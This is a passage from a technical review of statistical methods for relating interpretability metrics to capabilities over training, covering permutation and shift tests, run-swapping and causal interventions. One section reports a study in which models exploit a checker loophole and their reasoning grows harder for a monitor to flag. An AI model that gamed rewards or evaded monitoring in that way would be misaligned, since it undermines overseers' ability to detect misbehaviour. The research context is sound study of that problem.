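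A post-transition window shows whether the internal metric keeps changing after the capability has stopped, as it often does. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the layer that turns each input number into a vector, in networks trained on modular arithmetic. In simple feedforward networks, the rank at the transition was three to five times its final value and took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. An analysis that stopped at the transition would also have missed how far apart two networks with slightly different limits on their weight norm ended up. Their ranks were about 46 and 48 at the transition, but one network, which never fully generalised, ended at about 42, while the other fell to about 12.

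The same audit found that architecture affects how much of the change falls within a given window. In a transformer without LayerNorm, a component that rescales activations, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time the network grokked. Adding only LayerNorm reduced this to 25%. A difference between the two models' transition-window correlations could therefore come from the timing of this fall alone.

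A post-transition window also needs a rule for where it ends. In some of the networks, the rank levelled off and then collapsed again much later, as the weight norm roughly doubled. The audit therefore checks that the metric has plateaued instead of assuming that a long run has converged.

### Checkpoint spacing as a hidden window

A correlation weights every checkpoint equally, so a phase of training counts in proportion to the number of checkpoints saved in it. In the two-jump formula, a and b are fractions of the checkpoints, which match fractions of training only if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. If a researcher saves checkpoints ten times as often between 45% and 65% of the run as elsewhere, the correlation between the jumps at 50% and 60% falls from 0.82 to 0.47, even though the run is the same and the analyst has excluded nothing.

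If checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, a "whole-run" correlation is largely a correlation over early training, because most of the checkpoints fall there. With 200 checkpoints spaced this way from step 1 to step 100,000, about half come before step 316 and only 12 fall in the second half of the run. In the set of 20 Pythia checkpoints described earlier, 11 cover the first 512 of 143,000 steps.

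Weighting each checkpoint by the amount of training it represents restores the balance but lets a few late checkpoints dominate. Reporting each phase separately avoids choosing weights and is probably better if every phase has enough checkpoints.

### What a narrow window costs

Narrowing the window reduces the range of both metrics, which weakens real correlations as well as spurious ones. Suppose an interpretability metric rises in a straight line, accuracy depends on it directly, and measurement noise in accuracy limits their correlation to 0.90 over the whole run. In a window a quarter as long, the metric's standard deviation is a quarter as large but the noise is unchanged, so the expected correlation is only 0.46. Detecting a correlation with 80% power takes about 7 independent checkpoints if it is 0.90 and about 35 if it is 0.46, but the window contains only a quarter of the run's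 checkpoints.

The two unrelated metrics in the earlier straight-line example also correlate at 0.90 over the whole run, but at 0.36 in the shorter window. Telling 0.36 from 0.46 would take more than 500 independent checkpoints. Whether a correlation shrinks or persists in a narrower window is therefore weak evidence of whether the original was spurious or real. Saving more checkpoints within the window helps only if their noise is independent.

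Because any single window is partly arbitrary, it makes sense to repeat the analysis with several start and end points, chosen in advance, and to report all the results. In the two-jump example the correlation drops steadily towards zero as the window closes in on the jumps, a pattern that one window could not reveal. The results overlap heavily, so ten windows that agree are nowhere near ten confirmations. (Detectors meant to warn of grokking can be just as sensitive: in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), a window length of 5 gave false alarms in all three control runs and a length of 20 in none.)

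### Train–test consistency in grokking

Chou and colleagues compared whole-run and phase-by-phase correlations. They wanted to know whether metrics of a network's representation behave more alike on training and test data than accuracy does. For each metric, they computed one curve on the training data and one on the test data, and smoothed both with a cubic spline. They then correlated the two curves' changes from one checkpoint to the next, and called this correlation consistency.

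Over the full run, consistency was mostly negative or near zero for accuracy and loss, as expected when training performance improves long before test performance. It was close to 1 for the representation metrics on most tasks. When the researchers split the runs into phases, consistency fell markedly around the start and end of the transition. The full-run figures therefore hide weaker agreement in the stretch that matters most for grokking.

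The values near 1 call for some caution. Both curves come from the same weights and formula, so anything that alters the representation is likely to move them together. Differencing also removes little of the trend once a spline has smoothed the curves. But accuracy and loss went through the same processing without producing values near 1, so the method does not always produce such values. The result supports the claim that the representation develops similarly for seen and unseen examples, though it does not test whether that development is connected to capability.

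Another of the study's phase-by-phase measurements doesn't use correlation. It tracks the critical dimension, which is the smallest number of dimensions into which one can randomly project the representation and still have an even chance of separating the classes with linear boundaries. The critical dimension falls as the classes become easier to separate. Chou and colleagues found that roughly 20–80% of the total fall on training data, and 5–50% on test data, took place before the transition, depending on the task and the type of network. This is good evidence that representations start changing before grokking begins. It is weaker evidence about when particular changes happen, because a metric that fell steadily throughout training would also complete much of its fall before a late transition.

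Accuracy-based windows are hard to apply to runs that never grok, because those runs have no transition. Chou and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing one metric, the alignment between the last layer's neural tangent kernel and the correct labels. They took the difference in alignment between training and test data, averaged it over each phase of the grokking runs, and compared these averages with the largest difference the non-grokking runs reached at any time. The plateau averages were typically the highest and were well above that maximum. Another option would be to copy the window's step numbers from a matched grokking run.

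### Rolling correlations

A rolling correlation recalculates the coefficient within a fixed-length window as the window moves along the run. Each calculation uses the window's own averages, so changes much slower than the window have little effect on the coefficient, but trends within the window still affect it.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used one while training language models on tasks with a loophole. In the maths task, for example, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as correct. A second model, the monitor, read the reasoning the trained model wrote before its answer and judged whether it was exploiting the loophole. The researchers tracked the monitor's accuracy and an estimate of the mutual information between reasoning and output. The estimate measures how much more probable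 an output is given its own reasoning than given the reasoning from other attempts at the same prompt.

Both series were smoothed exponentially and averaged over seeds. Spearman's coefficient was then calculated for the whole run, and Pearson's in rolling windows of 50 evaluation points, or about 500 training steps. One set of models was rewarded for completing the task and for not being flagged by the monitor. Another set was also rewarded for high mutual information.

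| Task | Extra reward for mutual information | Whole-run Spearman | Mean rolling Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Programming | Yes | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Maths | No | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Maths | Yes | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Formalising theorems | No | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Formalising theorems | Yes | −0.42 | −0.04 |

In the programming task without the extra reward, most of the association appears within 500-step windows, so it does not come only from one slow decline over the run. In the maths task, the drop from 0.87 to 0.48 suggests that much of the association does come from such a decline. Some of that drop may come from switching coefficients, and computing both coefficients in both analyses would show how much.

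Anwar and colleagues conclude that the extra reward breaks the link between the two metrics, but the smaller range of accuracy with the reward could explain much of this result. The monitor's accuracy in the maths task fell to about 6% by the end of training without the reward, but stayed high with it and finished at about 94%. A metric that hardly moves can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. The large difference in final accuracy is better evidence that the reward works than the weaker correlations are.

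The rolling averages also rest on little independent data. The runs had roughly 135 to 200 evaluation points, enough for only about three or four separate windows of 50. Smoothing reduces the information further. If each new value gets a weight of 0.2, as the reported setting usually means, 50 points of unrelated noise carry about as much information as 11 independent points, and chance correlations of 0.3 are common. Averaging the seeds before correlating the metrics leaves a single series, which can't show whether the runs agree. Li, Fan and colleagues avoided this by correlating within each run first.

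Very short windows are even harder to interpret. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) correlated a ratio of singular values with validation loss in windows of seven points. The correlation was about −0.95 late in pretraining, about 0.83 after a change in the training data, and about −0.75 once the model began to overfit. The paper interprets these reversals as different phases of learning, and the first does follow the change in the data. But seven points of a smooth curve behave like a short piece of one of Yule's sine waves, so the coefficient will be close to 1 or −1 and will change sign whenever either metric changes direction. The average absolute correlation was 0.58 or 0.53, depending on a setting of the metric, while unrelated random walks would average a little over 0.4.

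*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) compares the accuracy of a network with that of a slightly perturbed copy to find when their fluctuations stop matching. It adds two safeguards that would suit most rolling analyses. It removes a linear trend inside each window of 20 epochs, and it compares the remaining correlation with a band that contains 95% of 250 correlations generated under the null hypothesis. It defines the point of separation as the centre of the first window where the correlation is inside that band, non-significant and below a fixed threshold. Detrending matters here because both networks keep improving after they separate, so their raw accuracies could stay correlated long after their fluctuations stop matching.

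## Choosing a permutation test that respects time order

Detrending, differencing and restricted windows all produce a correlation, and the researcher still has to judge whether it could be due to chance. The ordinary p-value assumes that the checkpoints are independent. A permutation test instead rearranges the data in ways that would not matter if the two metrics were unconnected, and recalculates the coefficient each time. If c out of n random rearrangements give a coefficient at least as large as the original, the p-value is

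p = (c + 1) / (n + 1).

The added ones count the original arrangement, so 19 rearrangements can't give a p-value below 0.05.

A permutation test works only if the rearranged items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The original ordering is then no more likely than any other to give the largest coefficient, and its coefficient falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This is true for any coefficient, and the data don't have to be normally distributed. With training metrics, it is hard to find exchangeable items to rearrange.

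### Why shuffling checkpoints is invalid

The simplest scheme, shuffling the checkpoints of one metric, wrongly assumes that checkpoints are exchangeable. Metrics often rise smoothly from step 1,000 to step 100,000, but the same values would very rarely occur in random order.

In the example with eight checkpoints, both metrics rise at every step, so of the 40,320 possible orders of one metric, the original gives the highest correlation. This makes p = 1/40,320, even though the two metrics' deviations from their trends are unrelated.

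Even when neither series has a trend, shuffling fails because it destroys autocorrelation. Over all possible shuffles of n checkpoints, the correlation between any two series has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.10 for 100 checkpoints. But for unrelated series of that length with autocorrelations of 0.95, the standard deviation is about 0.44, and for random walks it is about 0.49. The null distribution from shuffling, meaning the spread of correlations expected between unrelated series, is therefore four or five times too narrow, and the p-values are far too small. Running more shuffles doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same distribution.

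Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, tested shuffling on simulated pairs of independent island populations and got p-values below 0.05 in 30% to 92% of the simulations, depending on how the populations varied. Shuffling is valid if the values within each series are independent of one another. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies it to random walks to measure its failure, and to the walks' independent steps as a control, where the test is correct. Differencing can therefore make a shuffling test valid, but only if the resulting changes have no trend or autocorrelation.

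Changing the test statistic can also make shuffling approximately valid for long series. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) shows that this works if the statistic has the same limiting distribution with and without autocorrelation. In practice, this means dividing the coefficient by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation. The dependence between observations must fade quickly as the time between them grows, and the method can still fail on series that are not stationary.

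### Shifting one metric in time

A circular shift keeps the order of the checkpoints and changes only how the two metrics line up. The researcher slides one metric by d checkpoints, moves the values that fall off the end to the beginning, and recalculates the correlation. A series of n checkpoints has n − 1 possible shifts, few enough to try them all, as *The Platonic Brain* (2026) does when comparing representations of brain recordings. The test assumes that the shifted metric is stationary. Its null hypothesis is that the two metrics correlate no more strongly at their true alignment than at any other.

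Two metrics with a shared trend violate this assumption. If two straight lines cover the same run and one is shifted by a fraction f of its length, their correlation falls from 1 to 1 − 6f(1 − f), which is −0.5 for a shift of half the run. The same half-run shift would lower the correlation between two unrelated metrics from 0.90 to about −0.45 if the 0.90 came from their trends. The true alignment stands out only because both trends rise without interruption there.

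*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same failure in real training data. Over the full series, shuffling and circular shifts each gave false positives in all 2,000 control comparisons, where there was no link to detect. When the analysis left out the early stretch of rapid change, shuffling gave 61 false positives, or about 3%. The researcher therefore needs to remove the trend or choose a stable window before shifting the series.

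Even for a stationary metric, a shift of one or two checkpoints barely changes a smooth curve. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) notes that such shifts leave the series partly aligned, and that short recordings allow too few shifts large enough to avoid this. *Assessment of resampling methods for causality testing* draws shifts from between 5% and 95% of the series length, which excludes the smallest ones. Wrapping the series around also puts the last checkpoint next to the first, which can create an artificial jump.

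The truncated time-shift test avoids the wrap-around and allows for the similarity between neighbouring shifts. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, developed it independently. It has three steps:

1. Cut r checkpoints from each end of metric X.
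2. Slide a window of the remaining length along metric Y, from r checkpoints early to r checkpoints late, and calculate the correlation at each of the 2r + 1 alignments.
3. Count the alignments whose correlation is at least as large as the true one, including the true one. Call this number B, and reject independence at level α if B/(r + 1) ≤ α.

The divisor is r + 1 because, as Harris shows, dividing by the number of alignments, 2r + 1, can produce twice the intended rate of false positives. The reason for r + 1 is easiest to see when B = 1. Among any r + 1 consecutive alignments, no two are more than r steps apart, so at most one can score higher than all the other alignments within r steps of it. If Y is stationary and independent of X, each alignment is equally likely to do so, with probability at most 1/(r + 1).

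A result at the 5% level needs r to be at least 19, which means dropping 38 checkpoints of X. That would leave 105 of the 143 evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints. A run with only 20 checkpoints is too short for the test. In Harris's simulation with series of 300 values, the test with r = 19 gave 10 false positives in 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related pairs.

Yuan and Shou compared the truncated test with several alternatives on ten simulated systems, eight of which were stationary or probably stationary. The truncated test kept the false positive rate at or below 5% in all eight, while every alternative exceeded 5% in at least one. But it had lower power, detecting real links between autoregressive series less often than most of the alternatives did.

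For a metric that consists of a fixed trend plus stationary fluctuations, they also describe a version that subtracts the trend, shifts the residuals and adds the trend back. Every comparison then includes the trend, so the trend alone can no longer produce a small p-value. This works only if the subtracted trend has the right shape, which is hard to ensure, as the section on detrending showed.

The test can miss a real link when one metric lags the other, because the correlation then peaks away from the true alignment. The researcher can shift one metric before the test by a delay taken from theory or other runs. Yuan and Shou also suggest testing several plausible delays with a Bonferroni correction, but testing five delays raises the smallest useful r to 99, and few training runs have enough checkpoints for that.

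### Phase-randomised series and blocks

A surrogate is an artificial series that resembles one of the two metrics but is unrelated to the other. Phase randomisation makes a surrogate by splitting the metric into sine waves, shifting each wave by a random amount, and adding them up again. The surrogate has the same variance and autocorrelation as the original (computed as if the series were circular) but rises and falls at different times.

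This procedure assumes a stationary, linear process with normally distributed values, and a small p-value is evidence against independence only if those assumptions hold. In the island simulations, the false-positive rate was 4% when the populations met the assumptions and 21% when they were not stationary. The assumptions fit a metric that jumps once, as test accuracy does in grokking, particularly badly. The jump comes from many waves lining up at one step, and randomising their phases replaces it with fluctuations spread over the whole run.

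Block permutation can refer to two nearly opposite procedures. One cuts the run into blocks of consecutive checkpoints and shuffles the blocks while keeping the order within each. This preserves short-term autocorrelation but destroys slow drift, so it requires a stationary metric. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) uses this version and shows that, under suitable conditions, it becomes valid as the series gets longer. The blocks need to be longer than the span over which checkpoints stay correlated. With an autocorrelation of 0.95 between neighbours, checkpoints 20 apart still correlate at 0.36, and a run of 100 checkpoints contains only five 20-checkpoint blocks. Five blocks have 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't go below 1/120.

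The other version shuffles checkpoints only within blocks of training time, which preserves the slow drift from block to block but destroys the order inside each one. The study of multi-agent training found that this restriction controlled its false positives. If straight trends explain 90% of the variance in each of two unrelated metrics, they produce a correlation of only about 0.08 within blocks that each cover a tenth of the run. However, this version treats the checkpoints in a block as exchangeable, so smooth, autocorrelated curves can still produce false positives.

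Permutations can be restricted in a similar way when comparing finished models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* tested its metrics on 21 models and found a rank correlation of 0.839 between one metric, ANC, and transfer between languages. Permuting transfer scores across all the models gave a p-value of 0.0001, but permuting them only within model families gave 0.405. The first result could come entirely from differences between families. A second metric, ILO, was significant in both tests, with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.014. Permuting within families leaves less variation, so the p-value of 0.405 is not good evidence that ANC is unrelated to transfer within a family.

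### Swapping whole runs

If several runs are available, the researcher can leave the time order alone and rearrange the runs. The run-swap test has four steps:

1. Train n runs with identical settings and different random seeds, and save checkpoints at the same steps.
2. Correlate the interpretability metric with the capability metric within each run, and average the n coefficients.
3. Pair each run's interpretability metric with the capability metric of another run, and average again. Repeat this for all n! possible pairings, including the original one and those that leave some runs unswapped.
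4. Calculate p as the share of pairings whose average is at least as large as the original.

The test assumes that the runs are exchangeable, which independent runs with identical settings are. It does not require stationary metrics, because each curve keeps its trend, its jumps and its autocorrelation in every pairing. The null hypothesis is that knowing one metric's curve in a run tells you nothing about the other's beyond what is typical of all the runs. This matches Harris's definition of correlation between time series. (The component mismatch check in Pythia-1B uses a similar idea with the components of a single run.)

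Suppose four runs grok at 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of training, and an internal metric jumps slightly earlier each time, at 28%, 38%, 48% and 58%. The formula for two jumps gives these level correlations:

| | Accuracy, run A | Accuracy, run B | Accuracy, run C | Accuracy, run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal metric, run A | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Internal metric, run B | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
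| Internal metric, run C | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Internal metric, run D | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Metrics from different runs can't influence each other, yet they correlate at 0.71 on average. Metrics from the same run correlate at 0.96 on average, which is higher than the average for any of the other 23 ways to pair the runs, so p = 1/24.

That is also the smallest p-value four runs can give, because there are only 24 pairings. With three runs, even a perfect relationship can't reach the 5% level. A stricter criterion, which can give a smaller p-value, is that each accuracy curve has its highest correlation with the internal metric from its own run. The curves in the table meet this criterion. If the metrics were unrelated, the best match for each accuracy curve would be independent of the others, and the probability that all n curves match their own run best would be at most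 1/nⁿ.

| Runs | Smallest p-value from swapping | p-value if every curve matches its own run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 1/27 ≈ 0.037 |
| 4 | 1/24 ≈ 0.042 | 1/256 ≈ 0.004 |
| 5 | 1/120 ≈ 0.008 | 1/3,125 ≈ 0.0003 |

The researcher has to decide beforehand whether to match each accuracy curve to an internal curve or the reverse. Allowing either direction doubles the p-value, to 0.074 for three runs. If the match is imperfect, the p-value from the ordinary permutation test still applies.

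To test a single run, the researcher correlates its internal metric with its own accuracy, then with the accuracy of every other run, and compares the first correlation with the rest. The test needs at least 20 runs to reach p = 0.05, which is why Yuan and Shou call a large number of trials a luxury.

Run-swapping can detect a connection only when timing varies from run to run. If all four runs above grokked at 50% and the internal metric always jumped at 48%, every entry in the table would be 0.96. All the pairings would tie and p would be 1, even if the internal change caused the grokking. The test therefore suits Hu and colleagues' small arithmetic task, where timing varied widely between seeds, much better than their image classifiers.

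A significant result means that something specific to each run links the two metrics, but it might be a common cause. For example, an unusually small starting weight norm could make both metrics change earlier. Differences in settings can also be a common cause. If some runs have stronger weight decay, and this makes both metrics change earlier, swapping across all runs will detect the effect of weight decay. Swapping only among runs with the same settings avoids this. Two settings with three runs each allow 6 × 6 = 36 pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or about 0.028.

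This test would suit the 90 fine-tuning runs of Li, Fan and colleagues well. Swapping seeds within each combination of model and task would preserve the shared rise and levelling-off that were hard to remove by detrending.

### Permuting examples in a study of grammar

When a hypothesis about training curves concerns groups of test examples, the researcher can permute the examples. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* to look for something like grokking in pretraining, where there is no separate set of training questions to compare with test questions.

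In one experiment, small language models were trained on web text for 2,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 100 steps. Each checkpoint was tested on pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other contains an error, as in "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

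For each pair, the researchers extracted the short phrases that contain the contrast, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise. They then measured the lag, the number of steps between the exposed group reaching 80% accuracy and the unexposed group doing so.

To test the lag, they randomly reassigned the pairs to two groups of the original sizes, recalculated both accuracy curves at every checkpoint, and measured the new lag. They did this 1,000 times for each dataset and seed, and calculated p = (c + 1)/(n + 1) as above, with c counting the random splits whose lag was at least as long as the real one. The results for the main model, which has 60 million parameters, were:

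| Dataset | Lag in steps, by seed | p-value, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 500 / 200 / 100 | 0.001 / 0.003 / 0.087 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.682 / 0.911 / 0.706 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 500 / 300 / 400 | 0.001 / 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 300 / 900 / – | 0.001 / 0.001 / – |
| Irregular past participles | 500 / 600 / 500 | 0.001 / 0.001 / 0.002 |
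| "There" with raising verbs | 500 / 400 / 400 | 0.024 / 0.030 / 0.002 |

Five of the six datasets were significant in at least two seeds. (The missing value is a seed in which the unexposed group never reached 80%.) Muckatira and colleagues kept only these five for their main analysis. They had chosen the six from BLiMP's 67 datasets by rules that didn't depend on which group learned first, such as excluding datasets the model mastered too early or not at all, so five out of six is a fair summary of the result.

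Autocorrelation doesn't invalidate a test that permutes examples. The real and random groups all go through the same checkpoints in the same order, so every comparison includes the model's general improvement. While permuting time would test whether two curves move together, permuting examples tests whether the exposed pairs were learned earlier than randomly selected pairs from the same dataset.

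The exposed pairs may still differ from the others in ways besides exposure. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, and a model might learn those sooner without seeing the exact phrase. Random splits remove all differences between the groups at once, so a small p-value isn't evidence for exposure in particular. Matching the groups on word frequency would be a more specific test.

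The p-values may also be somewhat too small. Several sentence pairs can share a phrase such as "There is soon to", and these pairs usually fall in the same exposure group, while a random split often separates them. Reassigning all the pairs that share a phrase together would account for this. The agreement between seeds doesn't remove either concern, since all three models saw the same sentence pairs.

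The test also applies only to the lag. Muckatira and colleagues report that the effective rank of the model's internal grammar representations was higher after the transition than at step 100 in all five datasets. Any metric that rises early in training would show the same increase, and permuting examples between the groups doesn't test whether the rank is connected to the delayed learning.

Training networks on permuted labels, as *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) does, produces a control run rather than a permutation test, because permuting the labels changes what the network learns.

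### Searching over metrics, layers and lags

A researcher who computes 20 interpretability metrics in each of 12 layers has 240 correlations to test. If none of the metrics is connected to the capability, about 12 will still be significant at the 5% level on average. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. Swapping needs at least seven runs to give a p-value that small, so five runs aren't enough, however strong the relationship.

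Correcting with the maximum statistic avoids this limit. For each rearrangement, the researcher recalculates all 240 correlations and records only the largest. Each metric's corrected p-value is the share of these maxima, including the one from the original arrangement, that are at least as large as the metric's observed correlation. With five runs, the smallest possible corrected p-value is still 1/120.

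The rearrangement has to be the same for all the metrics. In a run-swap test, this means moving the accuracy curve from one run to another while keeping all 240 internal metrics of a run together, which preserves the correlations among them. Many of these metrics are usually near-duplicates, which makes the correction milder than Bonferroni's. If the 240 metrics carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the threshold would fall from about 3.7 standard deviations to about 2.8.

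The researcher needs to repeat every choice that depended on the data for each rearrangement. If they tried five lags and three windows and reported the best combination, they need to try the same 15 combinations on each rearrangement and keep the best result. *The Platonic Brain* describes the aim as a null with "the same selection advantage as the observed statistic". Comparing the best of many metrics' real correlations only with rearrangements of the metric that produced it gives p-values that are much too small.

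If some metrics are much noisier than others, their chance correlations will dominate the maxima and make links involving the stable ones harder to detect. Dividing each correlation by its standard deviation across the rearrangements puts the correlations on the same scale. The correction relies on the same assumptions as the permutation scheme, so a maximum taken over shuffled checkpoints is as invalid as a single shuffled correlation.

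| What the researcher permutes | What stays the same | Assumption | What a small p-value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single checkpoints | Only the set of values | Checkpoints are exchangeable | Usually just that the metrics have trends or autocorrelation |
| The alignment, by time shifts | Order and autocorrelation of each metric | The shifted metric is stationary | The metrics agree better at their true timing than at other timings |
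| The phases of a metric's sine waves | Variance and autocorrelation | Stationary, linear process with normal values | The correlation is stronger than unrelated series of this kind would give |
| The order of blocks | Order within blocks | Stationary metric, blocks longer than the autocorrelation | The metrics are linked on some timescale, if the blocks are long enough |
| Checkpoints within blocks | Drift from block to block | Checkpoints within a block are exchangeable | The metrics move together within blocks |
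| Whole runs | Each metric's full curve | Independent runs with identical settings | Something specific to each run links the metrics |
| Test examples between groups | The run, its checkpoints and the group sizes | Examples are exchangeable if the grouping is irrelevant | The groups differ in when the model learned them |

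## Using extra runs and interventions to separate two metrics

A permutation test can show that something specific to each run links two metrics, but not what the link is. Suppose the changes in an internal metric X and in a capability metric Y are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.6. At least three mechanisms produce this pattern:

- X affects Y. Each change in Y is 0.6 times the change in X, plus independent noise.
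- Y affects X in the same way.
- Neither affects the other, but a hidden factor Z affects both, and each correlates with Z at 0.77.

All three mechanisms generate the same distribution of pairs, so no statistic computed from the pairs can distinguish them, however many checkpoints there are. Seeing X change before Y doesn't distinguish them either, because Z may affect X sooner than it affects Y. But if a researcher raises X by one unit from outside, Y rises by 0.6 on average under the first mechanism and not at all under the other two.

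### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

| Design | What the researcher changes | Result that counts against a link | Alternative explanation if the metrics agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More seeds | Only the random seed | Runs with an early or large internal change gain the capability no earlier and no more fully | The seed affects both metrics through something else |
| Shifted timing | A setting that moves one event | The other event stays where it was | The setting changes the pace of all training |
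| Control runs | A setting that prevents the capability | The internal metric changes as it does in normal runs | The setting acts on the internal metric directly |
| Direct manipulation | The internal structure, during training | The capability develops as usual | The manipulation has side effects |

The order is rough, and a well-matched control run can be more convincing than a manipulation with large side effects.

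The simplest approach is to train with extra random seeds. The researcher records when each event happens in each run, or the value each metric reaches, and correlates these measurements across runs. Ten runs give about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.8, but about 29 runs are needed for the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. As in a run-swap test, the timing or strength of the internal change has to vary between runs.

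Changing a training setting can create the variation that seeds don't provide, but many settings change the pace of training as a whole. If halving the learning rate doubles the time everything takes, two unrelated events at steps 4,000 and 5,000 move to steps 8,000 and 10,000, and their timings correlate perfectly across learning rates. It is better to choose a setting that should affect one event through a known mechanism, and to try several settings of different kinds. If one of them greatly shifts the timing of the internal event but the capability still appears at its usual time, the capability probably doesn't depend on that event.

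A control run is set up so that the capability can't develop. If the internal metric still changes as usual, that change can't be sufficient for the capability. It may still be necessary, because the control run may lack something else the capability requires.

Comparing the correlation in normal runs with the correlation in control runs is uninformative. Suppose the internal metric rises in a straight line in normal runs and accuracy jumps halfway through, which gives a correlation of 0.87. In the control runs, accuracy stays at chance. The correlation is then undefined if accuracy is perfectly constant, and averages zero if accuracy fluctuates with independent measurement noise. This happens both when the metric is unrelated drift that rises just as far in the controls and when the metric causes the capability and the controls block both. The disappearance of the correlation is therefore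 not evidence of a link.

The internal metric's curve distinguishes these cases because, in the control runs, it rises in the first case and stays flat in the second. Researchers should therefore compare this metric between normal and control runs at the same training steps. They could also use controls that delay the capability instead of preventing it, so that accuracy still varies.

Even a clear difference between the curves is ambiguous if the setting acts on the metric directly. For example, turning off weight decay can prevent grokking, but it also directly affects any metric that depends on the size of the weights.

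A researcher can directly suppress or promote the internal structure during training, often by adding a penalty or reward to the loss. Suppressing the structure tests whether it is necessary for the capability, and promoting it tests whether more of it improves the capability. But a penalty rarely changes only its target, because it competes with the ordinary training objective and can distort other structures. A control run with a similarly strong penalty on something irrelevant would help measure these side effects.

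### Moving induction heads with a change of architecture

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues combined several of these designs in an early study of language models, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word-piece and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured it as the loss on the 50th word-piece of a text minus the loss on the 500th.

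In models with at least two layers, both metrics changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion word-pieces of training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. The researchers found no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay at that point. They also tested the models on the opening of a Harry Potter book. After the change, models were better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Induction heads would cause exactly this kind of error, so it is more specific evidence than the shared timing.

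Olsson and colleagues still saw a possible confounder. Models might learn at that point to combine the work of different layers, which could enable both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning. They also measured the large models at only 15 points in training, which makes a coincidence of timing less surprising.

They therefore changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current position with a vector called a key at each earlier position. An induction head needs keys that carry information about the preceding word-piece, and a standard transformer needs an extra layer to supply it. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head h could mix the two keys itself:

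new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where kⱼ is the key at position j and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. One layer is then enough to form an induction head.

If induction heads are the main mechanism, in-context learning should now appear in one-layer models and perhaps earlier in deeper ones. If they are only one of several contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In-context learning did appear in the one-layer models, where it had barely existed before, and appeared earlier in the deeper ones.

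The one-layer result is also evidence against the researchers' proposed confounder, at least in small models, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer for its heads to combine with. But smeared keys give every head information about pairs of neighbouring word-pieces, which other mechanisms could use too. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning, but not necessarily the whole mechanism. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads at test time removed almost all in-context learning, but the researchers had no such tests for their full-scale models.

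In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task with a modified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, the amount of text the model receives at once. For long contexts, doubling the length should therefore roughly quadruple that time. A capability that depends on the head should be delayed by about the same factor, which researchers can predict before training, making the timing test stricter.

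### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues manipulated an internal structure directly. They trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Early in training, some of its attention heads begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured this syntactic attention as the share of words for which the best head for each type of relation picked the right partner. The score rose sharply at a consistent point in every run, and accuracy on the BLiMP grammar benchmark began to climb soon afterwards.

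Across 25 finished BERT models trained with different seeds, the score had no significant correlation with either BLiMP accuracy or test loss. With 25 runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so a modest one could have gone unnoticed. The score may also matter only up to some threshold that all these models had passed by the end of training.

The researchers then added a term to the loss,

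new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words),

so that a positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. They trained three seeds with each setting. After 100,000 steps, the averages were:

| Syntactic attention | Test loss | GLUE (language understanding tasks) | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
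| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
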